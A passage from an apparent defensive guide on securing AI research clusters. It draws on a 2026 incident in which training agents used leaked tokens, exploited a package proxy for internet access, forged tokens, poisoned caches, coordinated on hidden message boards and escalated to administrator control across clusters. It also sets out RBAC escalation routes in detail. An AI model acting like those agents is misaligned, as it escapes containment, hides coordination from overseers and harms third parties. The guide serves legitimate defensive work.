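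Removing the shared login only partly fixed the problem. The rebuilt proxy still answered some requests from users who had not logged in, and on 9 July it issued anonymous tokens valid for a year. Anonymous access is at least as hard to attribute as a shared login, and it has no password to revoke. A better replacement is a login that OpenAI's scheduler creates for each run and cancels when the run ends.

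Separate logins would not have prevented the message board, though. METR found that the minimal permission needed to install packages was enough to leave messages, and that the proxy was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. Separate logins would have shown sooner which runs were writing to the board.

### Credentials already on the internet

Even if a laboratory removes every secret from its own cluster, its agents can still find other people's. In an OpenAI training run on 13 May, an agent that was missing a file used a Hugging Face token that someone had exposed online. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents found six more exposed tokens and used them to create a repository. On 9 July, they found a login for an account at another company in a public archive of pasted text, and they used the account to store files until 13 July.

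The 14 Hugging Face tokens that an agent found on 10 July were in a public dataset on Hugging Face. All of them allowed writing as well as reading.

Such leaks are common. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, which found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets. Among them were 237 Hugging Face tokens with write access and 8,557 keys for Google Cloud service accounts, one of which had full administrative control of a Kubernetes cluster. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Many of the credentials also give access to very little. Half of the exposed MongoDB databases held less than about 3 megabytes, and their names often suggested tutorials and side projects.

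Scanning might have caught the 14 tokens before the agents did. Hugging Face both issued the tokens and hosted the dataset, so it could have recognised its own tokens in an upload and cancelled them. Cancelling a token matters more than finding it, because if a scanner only emails the owner, the token keeps working until the owner acts. Deleting the dataset isn't enough either, because copies spread. Ayrey traced one Amazon key that someone had pasted into a chatbot. The conversation became part of a public dataset, which other users copied about 18 times.

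Expiry works even on leaks that nobody finds. Of the 6,802 MongoDB logins in Ayrey's scan, 6,121 (90 percent) still worked. If each had expired after 90 days, only recent leaks would still have been usable. Expiry would also have disabled any of the 14 tokens that were older than their permitted lifetime, but not the rest. After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens. Expiry would force them to do so regularly, but scripts would break if their owners forgot to replace the tokens.

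Neither measure would have reliably stopped the agents. They had found other tokens in May, and with hundreds available, cancelling 14 would probably only have delayed them. A laboratory cannot control what strangers publish, so it has to rely on limiting where its agents can connect. But it can scan its own datasets, images and transcripts before releasing them, and set its own tokens to expire.

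### What to use instead, and what it costs

The best way to keep credentials out of a sandbox is usually a broker, a small service outside the sandbox that holds them. When the agent requests a file or a model's answer, the broker adds the credential, sends the request and returns only the result. In METR's Hawk platform, the runner handles model calls this way, so the model's API key never enters the sandbox.

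A broker hides the credential but doesn't stop the agent from using it. If the broker will forward any request, an agent can do almost as much as it could with the credential. The broker should accept only a short list of operations and send each credential only to the service it belongs to. It also needs to identify which run made each request, or its records will have the same gap as those of OpenAI's proxy. This takes engineering for each service, adds a little delay to every call, and creates a valuable target that someone has to keep patched.

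Tailscale, whose private networking software Hugging Face used, recommends a version of this called a credential-injecting proxy. It says the one it sells would have kept agents from reading 136 keys they found in one of Hugging Face's secret stores. That may be right, but the agents might still have been able to use the keys through the proxy, depending on its rules. Tailscale also concedes that most of its customers have not looked at the technique because it is so new.

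Trusted parts of a job, such as the runner, often need their own credentials. Kubernetes can issue them a short-lived token that is bound to one pod and specifies which service should accept it. The program must reread the token before it expires, so older software that reads a password only at startup will fail partway through a long run. The receiving service must also check with Kubernetes that the pod still exists, or it will keep accepting a deleted pod's token until the token expires.

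Short token lifetimes don't help if someone steals the signing key, since the thief can then make new tokens. OpenAI reports that in July, agents forged a token with signing material from Hugging Face and used it to download a private 731-megabyte file. Signing keys need stricter protection than the tokens they sign, ideally in hardware or a service that signs on request and never releases the key.

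With workload identity, the cloud provider accepts a pod's short-lived Kubernetes token as proof of the pod's identity and returns temporary credentials, so nobody has to store a cloud password in the cluster. Other services can accept such proof too. One of the 136 keys was a reusable key for joining Hugging Face's private network, and the agents used it to enroll 181 machines. Tailscale argues that workload identity could have replaced this key.

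With workload identity, the operator has to define a cloud role for each kind of job and a rule for which pods may assume it. People also forget to delete the roles afterwards. Sharma and Sedai report that 51 percent of the workload identities Microsoft observed in production were completely inactive. Because any process in the pod can request the credentials, an operator should give the identity to the runner and not to the sandbox.

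Some systems accept only an ordinary password, which operators usually keep in an external secret store, a separate service that encrypts secrets, checks who is asking for them and records each request. Some stores can also create a temporary password for every request, but Tailscale describes this as a lot of work to set up and maintain.

An external store concentrates the risk, because a pod needs a credential to open it, and that credential may give access to more secrets than the pod needs. On 19 July, agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secrets manager, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An operator should divide the store so that each job can read only its own secrets, and should keep the monitoring system's credentials where research workloads cannot reach them.

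### An example with 500 pods

Suppose 500 pods each need one folder of data from a storage service. The cluster's operators could create a single token that opens all 500 folders and is valid for a year, and put it in every pod. Or they could give each pod its own token that opens only that pod's folder and lasts an hour, and have the pod renew it for as long as it runs.

An agent could copy its pod's token and post it where other agents can read it, without anyone noticing. A rough measure of the exposure is the number of folders the copied token opens multiplied by the number of hours it keeps working.

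| | One shared one-year token | 500 one-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| How long the copy works | 335 days, or 8,040 hours | At most 1 hour |
| Folders the copy opens | 500 | 1 |
| Exposure in folder-hours | 4,020,000 | At most 1 |
| What the storage log shows | The same name for all 500 pods | The pod the token came from |
| Pods cut off by cancelling it | 500 | 1 |
| Tokens to create | 1 a year | 12,000 a day |

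The hourly tokens are much safer, though by less than a factor of four million. An hour is long enough to copy a folder, and in July the Hugging Face credentials were on the message board within 26 minutes. A copied token expires, but an agent can collect a fresh one every hour while it stays in the pod. If the same flaw exposed all 500 pods, agents could collect all 500 tokens.

A token's lifetime and the set of folders it can open are separate settings, and an operator can get one right and the other wrong. If every token expired after an hour but could open all 500 folders, a single copied token would expose all of them for up to an hour, although the operator could still use the log to identify the pod it came from.

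The hourly tokens also make the cluster depend on the service that issues them. If that service is down for an hour, all 500 pods lose access to their data, whereas the one-year token would keep working. A team that cannot run such a service reliably could issue tokens that last a day. The service would then issue 500 tokens a day instead of 12,000, and a stolen token would create at most 24 folder-hours of exposure.

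## Limiting what each service account may do

A token that expires in an hour limits how long a thief can use it, but the damage possible in that time depends on the permissions of the account behind it. A token for an account that can only read the status of its own pod is barely useful to a thief, while one for an account that can create pods anywhere in the cluster may be more useful than an engineer's password. Research clusters tend to accumulate accounts with broad permissions because those permissions keep experiments from stopping on an error.

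### How Kubernetes decides a request

To list pods, create a sandbox, or do anything else in the cluster, a program sends a request to the API server. The server first identifies the requester. A pod's token names its service account and that account's namespace. The server also treats the account as a member of some built-in groups, including one that contains all service accounts in the cluster and one that contains all authenticated users.

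It then considers four things:

- **Identity:** the account and its groups.
- **Verb:** what the account wants to do, such as get, list, create or delete.
- **Resource:** the kind of object, such as pods or Secrets. Some objects have parts with permissions of their own, such as a pod's log.
- **Namespace:** where the object is. A few kinds, such as nodes, belong to the whole cluster.

RBAC stores the rules in roles and bindings. A role lists combinations of verb and resource, and a binding gives that role to a user, a group or a service account. Both come in a version for one namespace and a version for the cluster. An administrator can also bind a cluster-wide role inside a single namespace, which limits its permissions to that namespace. A cluster-wide binding grants the same role across the cluster, including in namespaces created later. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the roles alone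 who holds the permissions or where they apply.

Suppose the evaluation worker of run 17 sends a request to read a Secret in the namespace of run 18. The API server checks for a binding that grants the worker "get" on Secrets in that namespace. If there is none, it rejects the request.

RBAC has no deny rules and its permissions only add up, so an administrator cannot cancel an old grant by writing a stricter new one. To block a request, they have to find and change every binding that allows it, including bindings to groups. On a managed service, the cloud provider's identity system may also grant permissions in the cluster, and approval from either system is enough to allow a request.

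RBAC determines only whether an account may create pods. Admission control then checks the content of the request, including what those pods contain.

### An evaluation worker, before and after

The worker in this example does the job of the runner in METR's Hawk. It starts sandboxes, passes the agent's commands to them and collects the results.

| What the worker has to do | What a hurried team might grant | What the job needs |
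|---|---|---|
| Start and remove sandboxes | Create, change and delete pods in every namespace | Create and delete pods in the run's own sandbox namespace |
| Pass commands to a sandbox | Run commands in any pod in the cluster | Run commands in pods in that namespace |
| Follow progress and find errors | Read every object in the cluster, including Secrets | Read pods and their logs in that namespace |
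| Use its API key | Read all Secrets | No permission, because Kubernetes mounts the key in the worker's pod |
| Recover from unexpected failures | The built-in cluster-admin role | No permission, because an engineer steps in under a personal account |

The fourth row surprises many people because a pod can use a Secret that Kubernetes mounts for it even if its service account has no permission to read Secrets. Teams therefore don't need to grant that permission to make the key work.

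The sandboxes have no row because they need no permissions. Even with only the permissions in the right-hand column, the worker still has a lot of power inside one namespace. That is acceptable only if the namespace contains nothing of value besides the sandboxes.

### Permissions that grant more than they seem to

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* tells administrators to learn where privilege escalation could occur, that is, where an account can use its permissions to gain others that nobody meant to give it. Several permissions whose names sound minor make this possible.

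Permission to "list" Secrets exposes their contents as well as their names, so an engineer who grants it to let a tool see which Secrets exist also lets the tool read them. The same is true of "watch", which tools use to learn about changes. A safer rule allows only "get" and names the Secrets it covers. Even then, RBAC cannot limit access to individual keys within a Secret, so if a team stores a hundred keys in one Secret, an account that needs one of them can read them all.

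An account that can create pods in a namespace can in effect use every Secret and service account in that namespace, even if no rule grants it access to them, because whoever creates a pod chooses which service account it runs under and which Secrets it mounts. Permission to create Jobs, Deployments and other objects from which Kubernetes makes pods has the same effect. Permission to run commands in existing pods does too, because a command can use whatever its pod can use. RBAC cannot narrow any of this, so the remedy is to put workloads that should not share access in separate namespaces and to have admission control reject pods with dangerous settings.

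Some infrastructure software needs to issue tokens for service accounts. An account with that permission can act as any account the permission covers, so its real permissions include all of theirs. A reviewer who looks only at the account's own role will badly underestimate what it can do. An administrator can limit the permission to named accounts, which should rarely interfere with the software.

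The kubelet on each node accepts requests directly, and monitoring tools often have permission to contact it to collect measurements. The broad form of this permission also lets them run commands in the node's pods. Direct requests to the kubelet bypass admission control and do not appear in the API server's audit log, so a defender may not see the misuse. Kubernetes has narrower permissions that cover only the measurements.

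A wildcard, written as an asterisk, stands for every verb or every resource. It is dangerous partly because it also applies to resources added later. When a team installs software that adds a new kind of object to the cluster, every account with a wildcard on resources can immediately control those objects.

A wildcard on verbs also grants some that people rarely think about. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* warns about two, `escalate` and `bind`. Kubernetes normally stops an account from granting permissions it doesn't have, and these verbs lift that restriction. The guide also warns about accounts that can create persistent volumes, which can expose a node's files, or certificate signing requests, which can lead to a new login certificate. Kubernetes can't revoke such a certificate before it expires.

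An evaluation worker needs only pod creation and command execution from this list. If it has any of the others, someone should be able to explain why.

### One credential for many clusters

Hugging Face divided its systems among many clusters, which should have confined an intruder to one of them. But the connector for its internal tool for managing cluster access had a credential that undid much of this separation.

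According to OpenAI, shortly before midnight on 11 July an agent controlling a dataset worker used the worker's service account to read the Secret that held this credential. A worker that processes uploaded datasets has no obvious need for that credential. Around midnight, the agent used it to list about 54 Kubernetes destinations that the tool advertised and obtained administrator-equivalent access to one cluster. Early the next morning, agents created pods in two other connected clusters. In under 13 hours, they had gone from running code in one worker's pod to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

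Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) collects what Hugging Face has said about its own mistakes:

- The connector used one credential for all the clusters, and that credential belonged to `system:masters`, a built-in group of administrators. In Hugging Face's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere."
- The role of a storage driver, a program that attaches disks to pods, let it create pods anywhere in its cluster.
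- No admission policy rejected privileged pods or pods that mounted their node's files.
- The tool gave its full list of clusters, with their addresses, to a single short-lived client.

Choosing the `system:masters` group made the first mistake worse. Kubernetes lets members of that group skip RBAC entirely, so deleting roles and bindings does not reduce their access. An administrator who discovers such a credential during an intrusion has to revoke the credential itself, and in this case every cluster depended on it.

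The companies' versions of events don't quite match. OpenAI says the worker's own account read the connector's Secret. Delinea, drawing on Hugging Face, says the agents first gained control of a node and obtained 24-hour tokens for the storage driver, then read a production Secret with 136 keys, including the connector's credential. OpenAI describes administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and new pods in two more, whereas Delinea says the agents became administrators of two clusters within a second and reached most of those that accepted the credential. Perhaps OpenAI counted only the actions it could confirm in its agents' records. Both companies blame permissions that went far beyond the job, so for someone securing a cluster, the disagreement mainly affects whether to check the worker's account or the storage driver's first.

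Delinea reports that Hugging Face shut the connector down and is rebuilding it, but does not describe the new design. The natural replacement is a separate credential for each cluster, with only the permissions the connector needs there. Someone who stole one of these credentials could enter only one cluster, and the logs would show which credential they had used.

Where the new credentials are stored matters as much as how many there are. If all of them had been among the 136 keys, the agents would have collected them in the same read and been delayed by perhaps a few minutes. Each cluster's credential should be stored in its own Secret, preferably in that cluster, where accounts from other clusters cannot read it.

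The shared credential also added to the clean-up work. Hugging Face replaced credentials even on clusters that the agents had never accessed, and wiped and rebuilt a core cluster as a precaution. Delinea, which sells access-management software, argues that companies have to do this when they cannot show which systems a stolen credential was not used to access. That seems right, although any intrusion of this size would have required some of this work.

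### What the permission checks refused

In other parts of the same intrusion, narrow permissions successfully limited access. For example, the agent mentioned earlier with a production node's credentials could read about that node and its pod but was refused broader listings and Secrets.

OpenAI doesn't say which setting was responsible, but it was probably the separate set of rules that Kubernetes applies to nodes. These rules largely restrict each kubelet to objects connected with the pods on its own node. The kubelet can still fetch the Secrets that those pods mount, because the pods can't start without them. Someone who takes over a node can therefore expect to get those Secrets, which is a good reason to keep a pod with a valuable Secret off any node that runs sandboxes.

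Delinea lists further refusals from Hugging Face's records. The agents failed in 84 operations against the company's credential store and cluster keys, and in every attempt to change cloud resources through the node's cloud role. They made the destructive calls in a test mode that only reports whether a call would succeed, and the results show that the role's permissions would have blocked real ones.

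Delinea counts five controls that held and calls four of them authorisation decisions. This slightly overstates the role of authorisation, Delinea's own field, because one of the four kept the agents from reaching a production database over the network, which most engineers would call a network restriction. Its point about timing is stronger, because the refusals took effect at once and without human action, while Hugging Face's detection system connected the warning signs but did not rate them as urgent or wake the team on call.

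Refusals did not end the campaign, though, because the agents lost almost nothing when a request failed and could try another account. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, only 271 belonged to the phases that reached its internal systems. Thousands of refusals offer little protection if one account has the permissions an attacker needs, so an administrator with limited time should restrict the most powerful accounts first.

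### Over-permissioned accounts at OpenAI

OpenAI had similar faults in its own cluster. In its Black Hat talk on 5 August, which Willison quotes, the company said that its agents had exploited misconfigured service accounts, "in particular over-permissioning of specific service accounts". The agents harvested credentials from the cluster and eventually became its administrators.

This happened on 19 July, after the Hugging Face intrusion and separately from it. The permissions delayed the agents only briefly. According to OpenAI's timeline, they had full control of a node at 15:59 UTC and had created a privileged pod by 16:35. They did this with tokens belonging to controllers, the programs that keep a cluster in the state its administrators have specified. They had obtained the tokens through a compromised identity connected with Kubernetes Secrets. OpenAI's report does not name the accounts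 that had too many permissions or explain how they got them.

Some of the excess permissions extended beyond Kubernetes. Agents used credentials taken during the same run to create public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. These direct internet traffic to a company's servers and may have exposed part of the research infrastructure. A research cluster seldom needs to create public load balancers itself, and OpenAI has since applied controls to prevent it. Responders also deleted six pods that the agents had created, closed the route to administrator rights and began a full rebuild of the cluster.

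At both companies, the useful permissions belonged to supporting software: a storage driver and a connector at Hugging Face, and controllers at OpenAI. The programs that serve the sandbox therefore deserve most of the review time. Agent safety teams naturally examine the sandbox's own account first, and it is usually quick to check.

### Cutting permissions to what the work needs

Limiting permissions starts with an inventory of every binding in the cluster, showing which accounts it covers, what it allows and who needs it. Who needs it is the hardest part to establish. If nobody can say what a binding is for, it goes on the list for removal.

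Bindings to built-in groups come first because each covers many identities. McCune and Savla (2026), in *Guarding the gates*, searched the bindings of more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous permissions granted to everyone who has logged in, to everyone who has not, or to the anonymous user. A grant to everyone who has logged in includes every service account, and therefore every sandbox with a token. A grant to anonymous callers applies even to a sandbox whose token the team has removed.

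In Kubernetes, an operator is a program that manages other software in the cluster, such as a database. Operators from outside suppliers usually come with their own roles, which engineers accept on installation, often without reading them. *OperTraitors* (Yakim, 2026) introduces a tool that audits operators' privileges and flags excessive ones. On a platform that creates a namespace for every run, engineers need to inspect only the template that generates the roles and any namespaces that someone has edited by hand.

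#### Comparing grants with use

The API server's audit log can record each request, the account that made it and the binding that allowed it, although a self-managed cluster records nothing until it has an audit policy. Comparing the log with the inventory shows which permissions are unused. The comparison should cover a long enough period to include infrequent tasks, because two weeks of logs will show what an evaluation worker does every day but may miss a monthly clean-up or the recovery of a failed node.

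On a cluster that runs agents, the log may also include requests that an agent should not have made. If agents have been reading Secrets through a worker's account for a month, the permission will look well used. Before deciding that any of the permissions described above is necessary, the reviewer should check that the software's own code makes the request. Requests made straight to a kubelet won't be in the log.

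#### Removing the excess

Administrator roles and wildcard permissions should be removed first, then access to Secrets across namespaces. RBAC has no trial mode that logs denials without enforcing them, so the safest test is to run a copy of the workload in another cluster. An administrator can also query the API server to check whether an account may perform an action, without performing it. This check is worth repeating after each removal, because a forgotten second binding may still allow the request.

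Separate accounts make permissions easier to limit, because no narrow role fits both a program that collects logs and one that deletes finished pods. Giving each job its own account, as in Hawk, also lets an administrator revoke one job's access without affecting the others.

Many pods never call the API server and should have no token. The setting described earlier stops Kubernetes from mounting one, but it affects only new pods, so a long-running pod keeps its token until someone replaces the pod. When a pod doesn't use its account, removing the token is a better use of time than perfecting the account's role.

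#### When to use a separate cluster

Namespaces do not fully separate workloads, because some objects apply to the whole cluster and all pods depend on the same control plane. Namespaces and roles also cannot restrict an agent that gains cluster administrator rights. Evaluations that test hacking ability or run with safeguards off should therefore have their own cluster, with no production services or other teams' training jobs.

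Separate clusters cost more to run, because each needs its own upgrades and monitoring, and expensive machines may stand idle in one while jobs queue in another. A small laboratory could reasonably keep ordinary evaluations together and separate only the riskiest. But separation achieves little if the tools that manage the clusters hold one credential for all of them. Agents created privileged pods in more than one place, including a Hugging Face sandbox cluster that they reached from production. An assessor should ask which credentials work in more than one cluster. If a credential works in both a high-risk cluster and another one, nothing inside either cluster should be able to read it.

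### When a cut goes too far, and how grants grow back

If an administrator removes a permission that a program needs, the API server rejects the program's requests with a "forbidden" error. The problem is easy to fix when the program fails immediately. For example, an evaluation worker that cannot create sandboxes stops in its first minute, and the error message lists the account, verb and resource, so the fix takes another minute.

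Other failures take longer to notice. A clean-up program that can no longer delete pods may log an error that nobody reads while old sandboxes fill the cluster. A controller may keep retrying and just seem slow. Some permissions are needed only during an upgrade or a recovery, when people are least willing to deal with a missing role. Google Cloud advises against deleting the roles and bindings that Kubernetes creates for its own components, which a reviewer might think are unnecessary.

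Removing too many permissions can also affect the agents. If a sandbox fails to start properly or a tool stops working, the task becomes harder or impossible, and OpenAI's agents went looking for other routes because their tasks were blocked. After a large cut in permissions, it makes sense to run a few known tasks from start to finish before launching thousands of agents.

When a run fails because of a missing permission, engineers are tempted to grant far more than that permission. An engineer whose run has stalled on expensive reserved machines can clear the error by assigning cluster-admin, and once the run works, nobody has a reason to revisit the grant. Kubernetes bindings don't expire, so a team that wants temporary grants needs another tool or a scheduled job to delete them.

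Red Hat's *5 kubernetes rbac mistakes you must avoid* suggests that some administrators granted cluster-admin widely when they moved to RBAC from a more permissive system, to reproduce the access they had before. Red Hat adds that service accounts typically don't need that role. It also warns about role aggregation, which automatically adds new permissions to existing roles. An account can therefore gain permissions without anyone editing its role or its binding, and a review that checks only for edits will miss the change.

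A team can slow this drift by keeping roles and bindings in version control and requiring a second person to approve certain grants: access to Secrets, pod creation outside the run's namespace, token issuing, kubelet access, wildcards and administrator roles. A daily comparison between the approved files and the live cluster will catch manual changes. The second approval should be quick to get, even at night, or engineers will keep a powerful account in reserve to avoid asking.

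## Controlling outbound traffic and the services that relay it

An agent whose service account has no Kubernetes permissions can still connect to any server the network lets it reach, and that server may have connections of its own. Engineers who say that a workload has no internet access usually mean that it cannot connect to a website directly. According to OpenAI, this was true of the workloads in the July incident, but their agents reached the internet by having the package proxy send requests for them.

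### Direct and transitive access

A workload has direct access to a service if it can open a network connection to that service. It has transitive access to anything the service can reach on its behalf, and to anything the next service can reach in turn. A claim that a workload has no internet access therefore covers every service in the chain. To check the claim, an assessor can list the services the workload can connect to, add whatever each of those can connect to, and continue until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the final list, the workload stays offline only as long as the software in between works correctly.

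An assessor can limit this list to what each service contacts when it works as designed, or include everything the service could contact if an agent took control of it. For a package proxy, the first method might add five package sites, while the second may add every address on the internet. Agents found several zero-days in OpenAI's proxy, so the longer list is safer for capable models.

| Service | Why workloads use it | Where the path can lead | What closes it |
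|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | To install software | Through the proxy to package sites, or to any site it can be made to contact | A fixed copy of the packages on a machine with no outbound connections |
| Web cache | To read web pages | Through the cache to live websites, including ones that accept uploads | Stored pages only, and no requests that send data |
| Name resolution | To turn names into network addresses | Through the cluster's name service to name servers outside | A name service that gives sandboxes only internal names |
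| Storage | To load data and save results | Into a folder that other runs or the public can read | A separate folder for each run, and a list of permitted storage accounts |
| Private links | To join two internal networks without crossing the internet | Into a network with looser rules | Removing unneeded links and filtering the rest at both ends |
| Cloud APIs | To manage machines and networks | Through a new route that the workload creates for itself | Denying network changes to every research identity |

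Name resolution is easy to overlook. A sandbox with every other connection closed can often still look up domain names, and the cluster's name service forwards any it doesn't know to outside servers. Whoever runs those servers sees the names, so a lookup can carry a small amount of data out of the cluster in the name itself.

Cloud providers typically serve many customers' storage from the same addresses, so a firewall rule that lets a job save its results may also let an agent write to another customer's account. The operator also needs a rule in the cloud provider's own settings that lists the permitted accounts.

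Even an approved destination can relay messages. During the intrusion at Hugging Face, agents sent instructions to the compromised workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and the workers uploaded their results to the same place. A firewall that filtered traffic by destination would probably have allowed it.

### How OpenAI's package proxy became a way out

The proxy was Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, which OpenAI hosted on its own machines. OpenAI wanted agents to install what they needed more reliably and with less direct outside access. It also wanted its network controls to keep workloads away from prohibited destinations and to show what each model was doing.

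The design worked against these aims by letting workloads write to a server that they only needed to read from. OpenAI's timeline calls their shared login a reader credential, yet agents stored files on the server as early as 20 April. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) refers to an upload credential that someone had left behind. In either case, the agents did not need a software flaw to start the message board.

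The server also fetched outside addresses on request, as package proxies do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the proxy had internet access only for downloading and installing packages. But only the proxy's own software seems to have enforced that limit, because agents that got past it could reach unrelated websites.

Finally, many runs shared one instance, so agents that were supposed to work alone could discover that other agents were running. METR found that agents saw traces of other agents' package installations before any of them had tried to communicate. One agent noted in its reasoning that the cache showed what other users had fetched.

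A caching proxy is hard to make read-only because it stores what its users request, so each request can change what the next user sees. When agents rebuilt their message board in July, they stored their messages as directory names in the cache, which required no more permission than installing a package. Removing upload permission would not have prevented this.

#### From notes to internet access

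The agent with the blocked spreadsheet task left a file on the proxy by accident on 8 May. The first deliberate note followed on 12 May, and other agents found it while exploring the server. On 26 May agents used the proxy to reach the internet, relying partly on what they had read on the board. They exploited server-side request forgery, a type of flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to addresses it should not contact. In June they made the proxy send a request to one of its own internal interfaces, so the flaw can expose internal services as well as the internet.

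Agents in an unrelated workload also misused the web cache on 26 May. They had permission to use it, but they sent requests through it that created and changed material on Hugging Face. They then set up a small relay on a Hugging Face service that runs users' applications. The relay was working within 50 minutes of their first write and carried a web search a minute later. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion. The incident shows why an operator who approves a website should also decide which actions to allow there, since publishing a program is much riskier than reading a page.

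#### The rebuild

By early July, agents had administrator control of the proxy and had overloaded it. OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. The rebuild removed the shared login, blocked the parts of the proxy with the known flaw, and restricted the types of request agents could make. At 12:56 that day, the proxy rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses.

At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt proxy came online, agents used it to reach a public bug-tracking site. That afternoon they started a new message board. METR says the main board, which started about five hours after the first, had over 50 participants and more than a thousand messages within a few hours.

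On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection even though the agent controlled the machine, so the agent got around them by exploiting the proxy.

### Configuration faults and zero-days

OpenAI could have changed the three design features above without waiting for JFrog. It could have given workloads a login that could not upload files, run separate instances, and used a firewall to limit which addresses the proxy's machine could contact. The zero-days were different, since nobody at OpenAI or JFrog knew about them when agents first used them. By class, the agents exploited:

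- server-side request forgery, which gave them internet access;
- a faulty signature check on login tokens, which gave them administrator rights in June;
- cache poisoning, from 9 July, which let them store their own container image under the name of a trusted one;
- unsafe deserialisation, on 13 July, in which the server ran code hidden in a package while unpacking it.

OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substituted image. But the attempt shows that a package proxy can carry harmful software in as well as data out, and every cluster that trusts the proxy will run what it supplies.

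Anonymous access, which lets people use Artifactory without logging in, is harder to classify. After the rebuild, agents did several things without a login, including creating the new board. In a notice dated 27 July 2026 in *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, JFrog says that the flaws it had just fixed could together allow a critical attack if anonymous access is on. JFrog adds that the setting is off by default and not recommended for production.

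The notice suggests that OpenAI's configuration made the flaws much worse, but OpenAI does not say in its report whether anyone had turned the setting on. In August, JFrog disclosed that some versions could give an anonymous user's token to someone who had not logged in, even with anonymous access off. If OpenAI ran one of those versions, that flaw could explain some of the anonymous activity. An assessor should therefore check the setting and test what the server allows without a login.

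If a team does need anonymous access, JFrog's *Artifactory 7.84.10 Self-Hosted* advises giving anonymous users read-only access to the relevant repositories. That is sensible, but read-only access to a cache may still let users leave messages.

### Why fixing one flaw was not enough

The rebuild closed the route that agents had used to become administrators, but it kept the conditions that made the proxy useful to them. The server could still contact the internet, many agents could still reach it, and they could see what others had left there. Any new flaw that let a user choose where the server sent its requests would let agents reach the internet through it again.

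JFrog published 43 security advisories for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August, compared with eight in all of 2024. At least six of the 43 concern ways to make the server send requests it should not, in code for several package formats and sources. The increase presumably reflects closer scrutiny of the product after the incident as well as the agents' discoveries. But it shows that many similar faults can remain in a large program after one is fixed.

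JFrog instead concludes that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security. It says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't specify which event. If it means the early July outage, agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Fast patching matters a great deal against attackers who use published flaws, and self-hosted servers are often patched late. But patching quickly cannot protect against a flaw that an agent finds before the vendor does.

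JFrog has also made some defaults stricter, which is more useful to a cluster operator. Since 5 September, Artifactory has by default blocked the installation of plugins sent over the network. Agents with administrator rights had used plugins to run commands on OpenAI's server in June and July.

### Five levels of network access

Operators can choose from several arrangements, listed here from the strictest to the most permissive. Each one rules out some research.

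| Arrangement | What the agent can use | Research it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Files already in its container | Browsing, installing new software, and tasks that span several machines |
| Prebuilt images | Software that engineers installed beforehand, and the task's own containers | Tasks where choosing and downloading software is part of the work |
| Read-only package snapshot | Any package in a copy frozen on a certain date | Work that needs newer or missing packages, and browsing |
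| One proxy per run, with an allowlist | Current packages from approved sites | Open-ended browsing and use of unapproved sites |
| Live fetching under review | Web pages that a service fetches after a check | Logging in to sites, submitting forms, and tasks that need many quick requests |

A sandbox with no network access can still be used for mathematics, puzzles and many programming tasks, because evaluation software such as METR's Hawk can send it commands through the Kubernetes API.

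Prebuilt images suit evaluations with a fixed list of tasks. In ExploitGym, for example, the target program runs in a separate container, so the agent needs a connection to that container but not to the internet. Engineers have to build, store and update an image for each kind of task. If they leave out a package, the task may become impossible. The machines that build the images need internet access, so agents must not be able to reach them.

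A snapshot server gives agents more freedom without the features that made OpenAI's proxy dangerous. It doesn't need to contact the internet, and its contents don't depend on what anyone requests, so one agent cannot leave a message for another by requesting something. It should also hide download counts and access records, which do change with use. The drawbacks are that the copy takes up storage space, its packages become outdated, and someone has to refresh it. For most training that involves installing software, this seems the best compromise.

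With one proxy per run, agents can install the latest packages, and a message left in one run does not reach the next. But the agents within a run, often thousands of them, can still find each other through the proxy's cache. Preventing that would require a proxy for each agent, which would add considerable memory use and start-up time. The proxy also needs internet access, so an agent that takes control of it can reach whatever the surrounding firewall permits.

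An allowlist permits traffic to named destinations and blocks the rest. It works best when visitors can't upload anything to those destinations, but package and code-hosting sites are designed to accept uploads. Limiting OpenAI's proxy to approved sites would have kept agents off the bug tracker but might not have protected Hugging Face, which laboratories have good reason to approve because their researchers download models and datasets from it. The list should therefore also specify download-only access wherever the proxy can enforce it.

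Some research needs current web pages, such as tests of whether an agent can answer questions about recent events. A reviewed fetching service can check each address, retrieve the page and record which run requested it. The address can contain data, so even a service that only reads pages can leak information. An experiment that requires logging in to real websites needs more access than any of these five arrangements offers, and it probably also needs a model that the laboratory trusts more.

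### Did OpenAI need the proxy?

The technology news site The Stack quotes Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, as calling access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary" for downloading software. Keirstead would have agents send their requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would then put the packages in a read-only location.

Keirstead also asked why OpenAI had not made outbound traffic impossible, and pointed out that high-security tests often use a hardware data diode, which passes data in only one direction. A diode could let packages into a snapshot server while preventing it from sending data out. It would be harder to use around a whole training run, which has to return results.

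OpenAI had real reasons for using a proxy. An agent in training may ask for software that nobody anticipated, and people could not approve requests from thousands of short-lived containers quickly enough. If another agent approved them, attackers could try to mislead it. But these reasons only justify having a supply of packages, which a snapshot can provide without a live connection. Keirstead's criticism is persuasive for ExploitGym, where engineers knew the tasks in advance and had turned off the usual safeguards. OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research container environment after the incident.

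### What a default-deny policy covers

A default-deny policy blocks all traffic in a namespace, so the operator has to allow each necessary connection separately. For example, a sandbox that uses a package snapshot needs a policy allowing outgoing traffic to the snapshot server on a single port. If the server's namespace also denies traffic by default, a second policy has to allow the incoming traffic from the sandbox.

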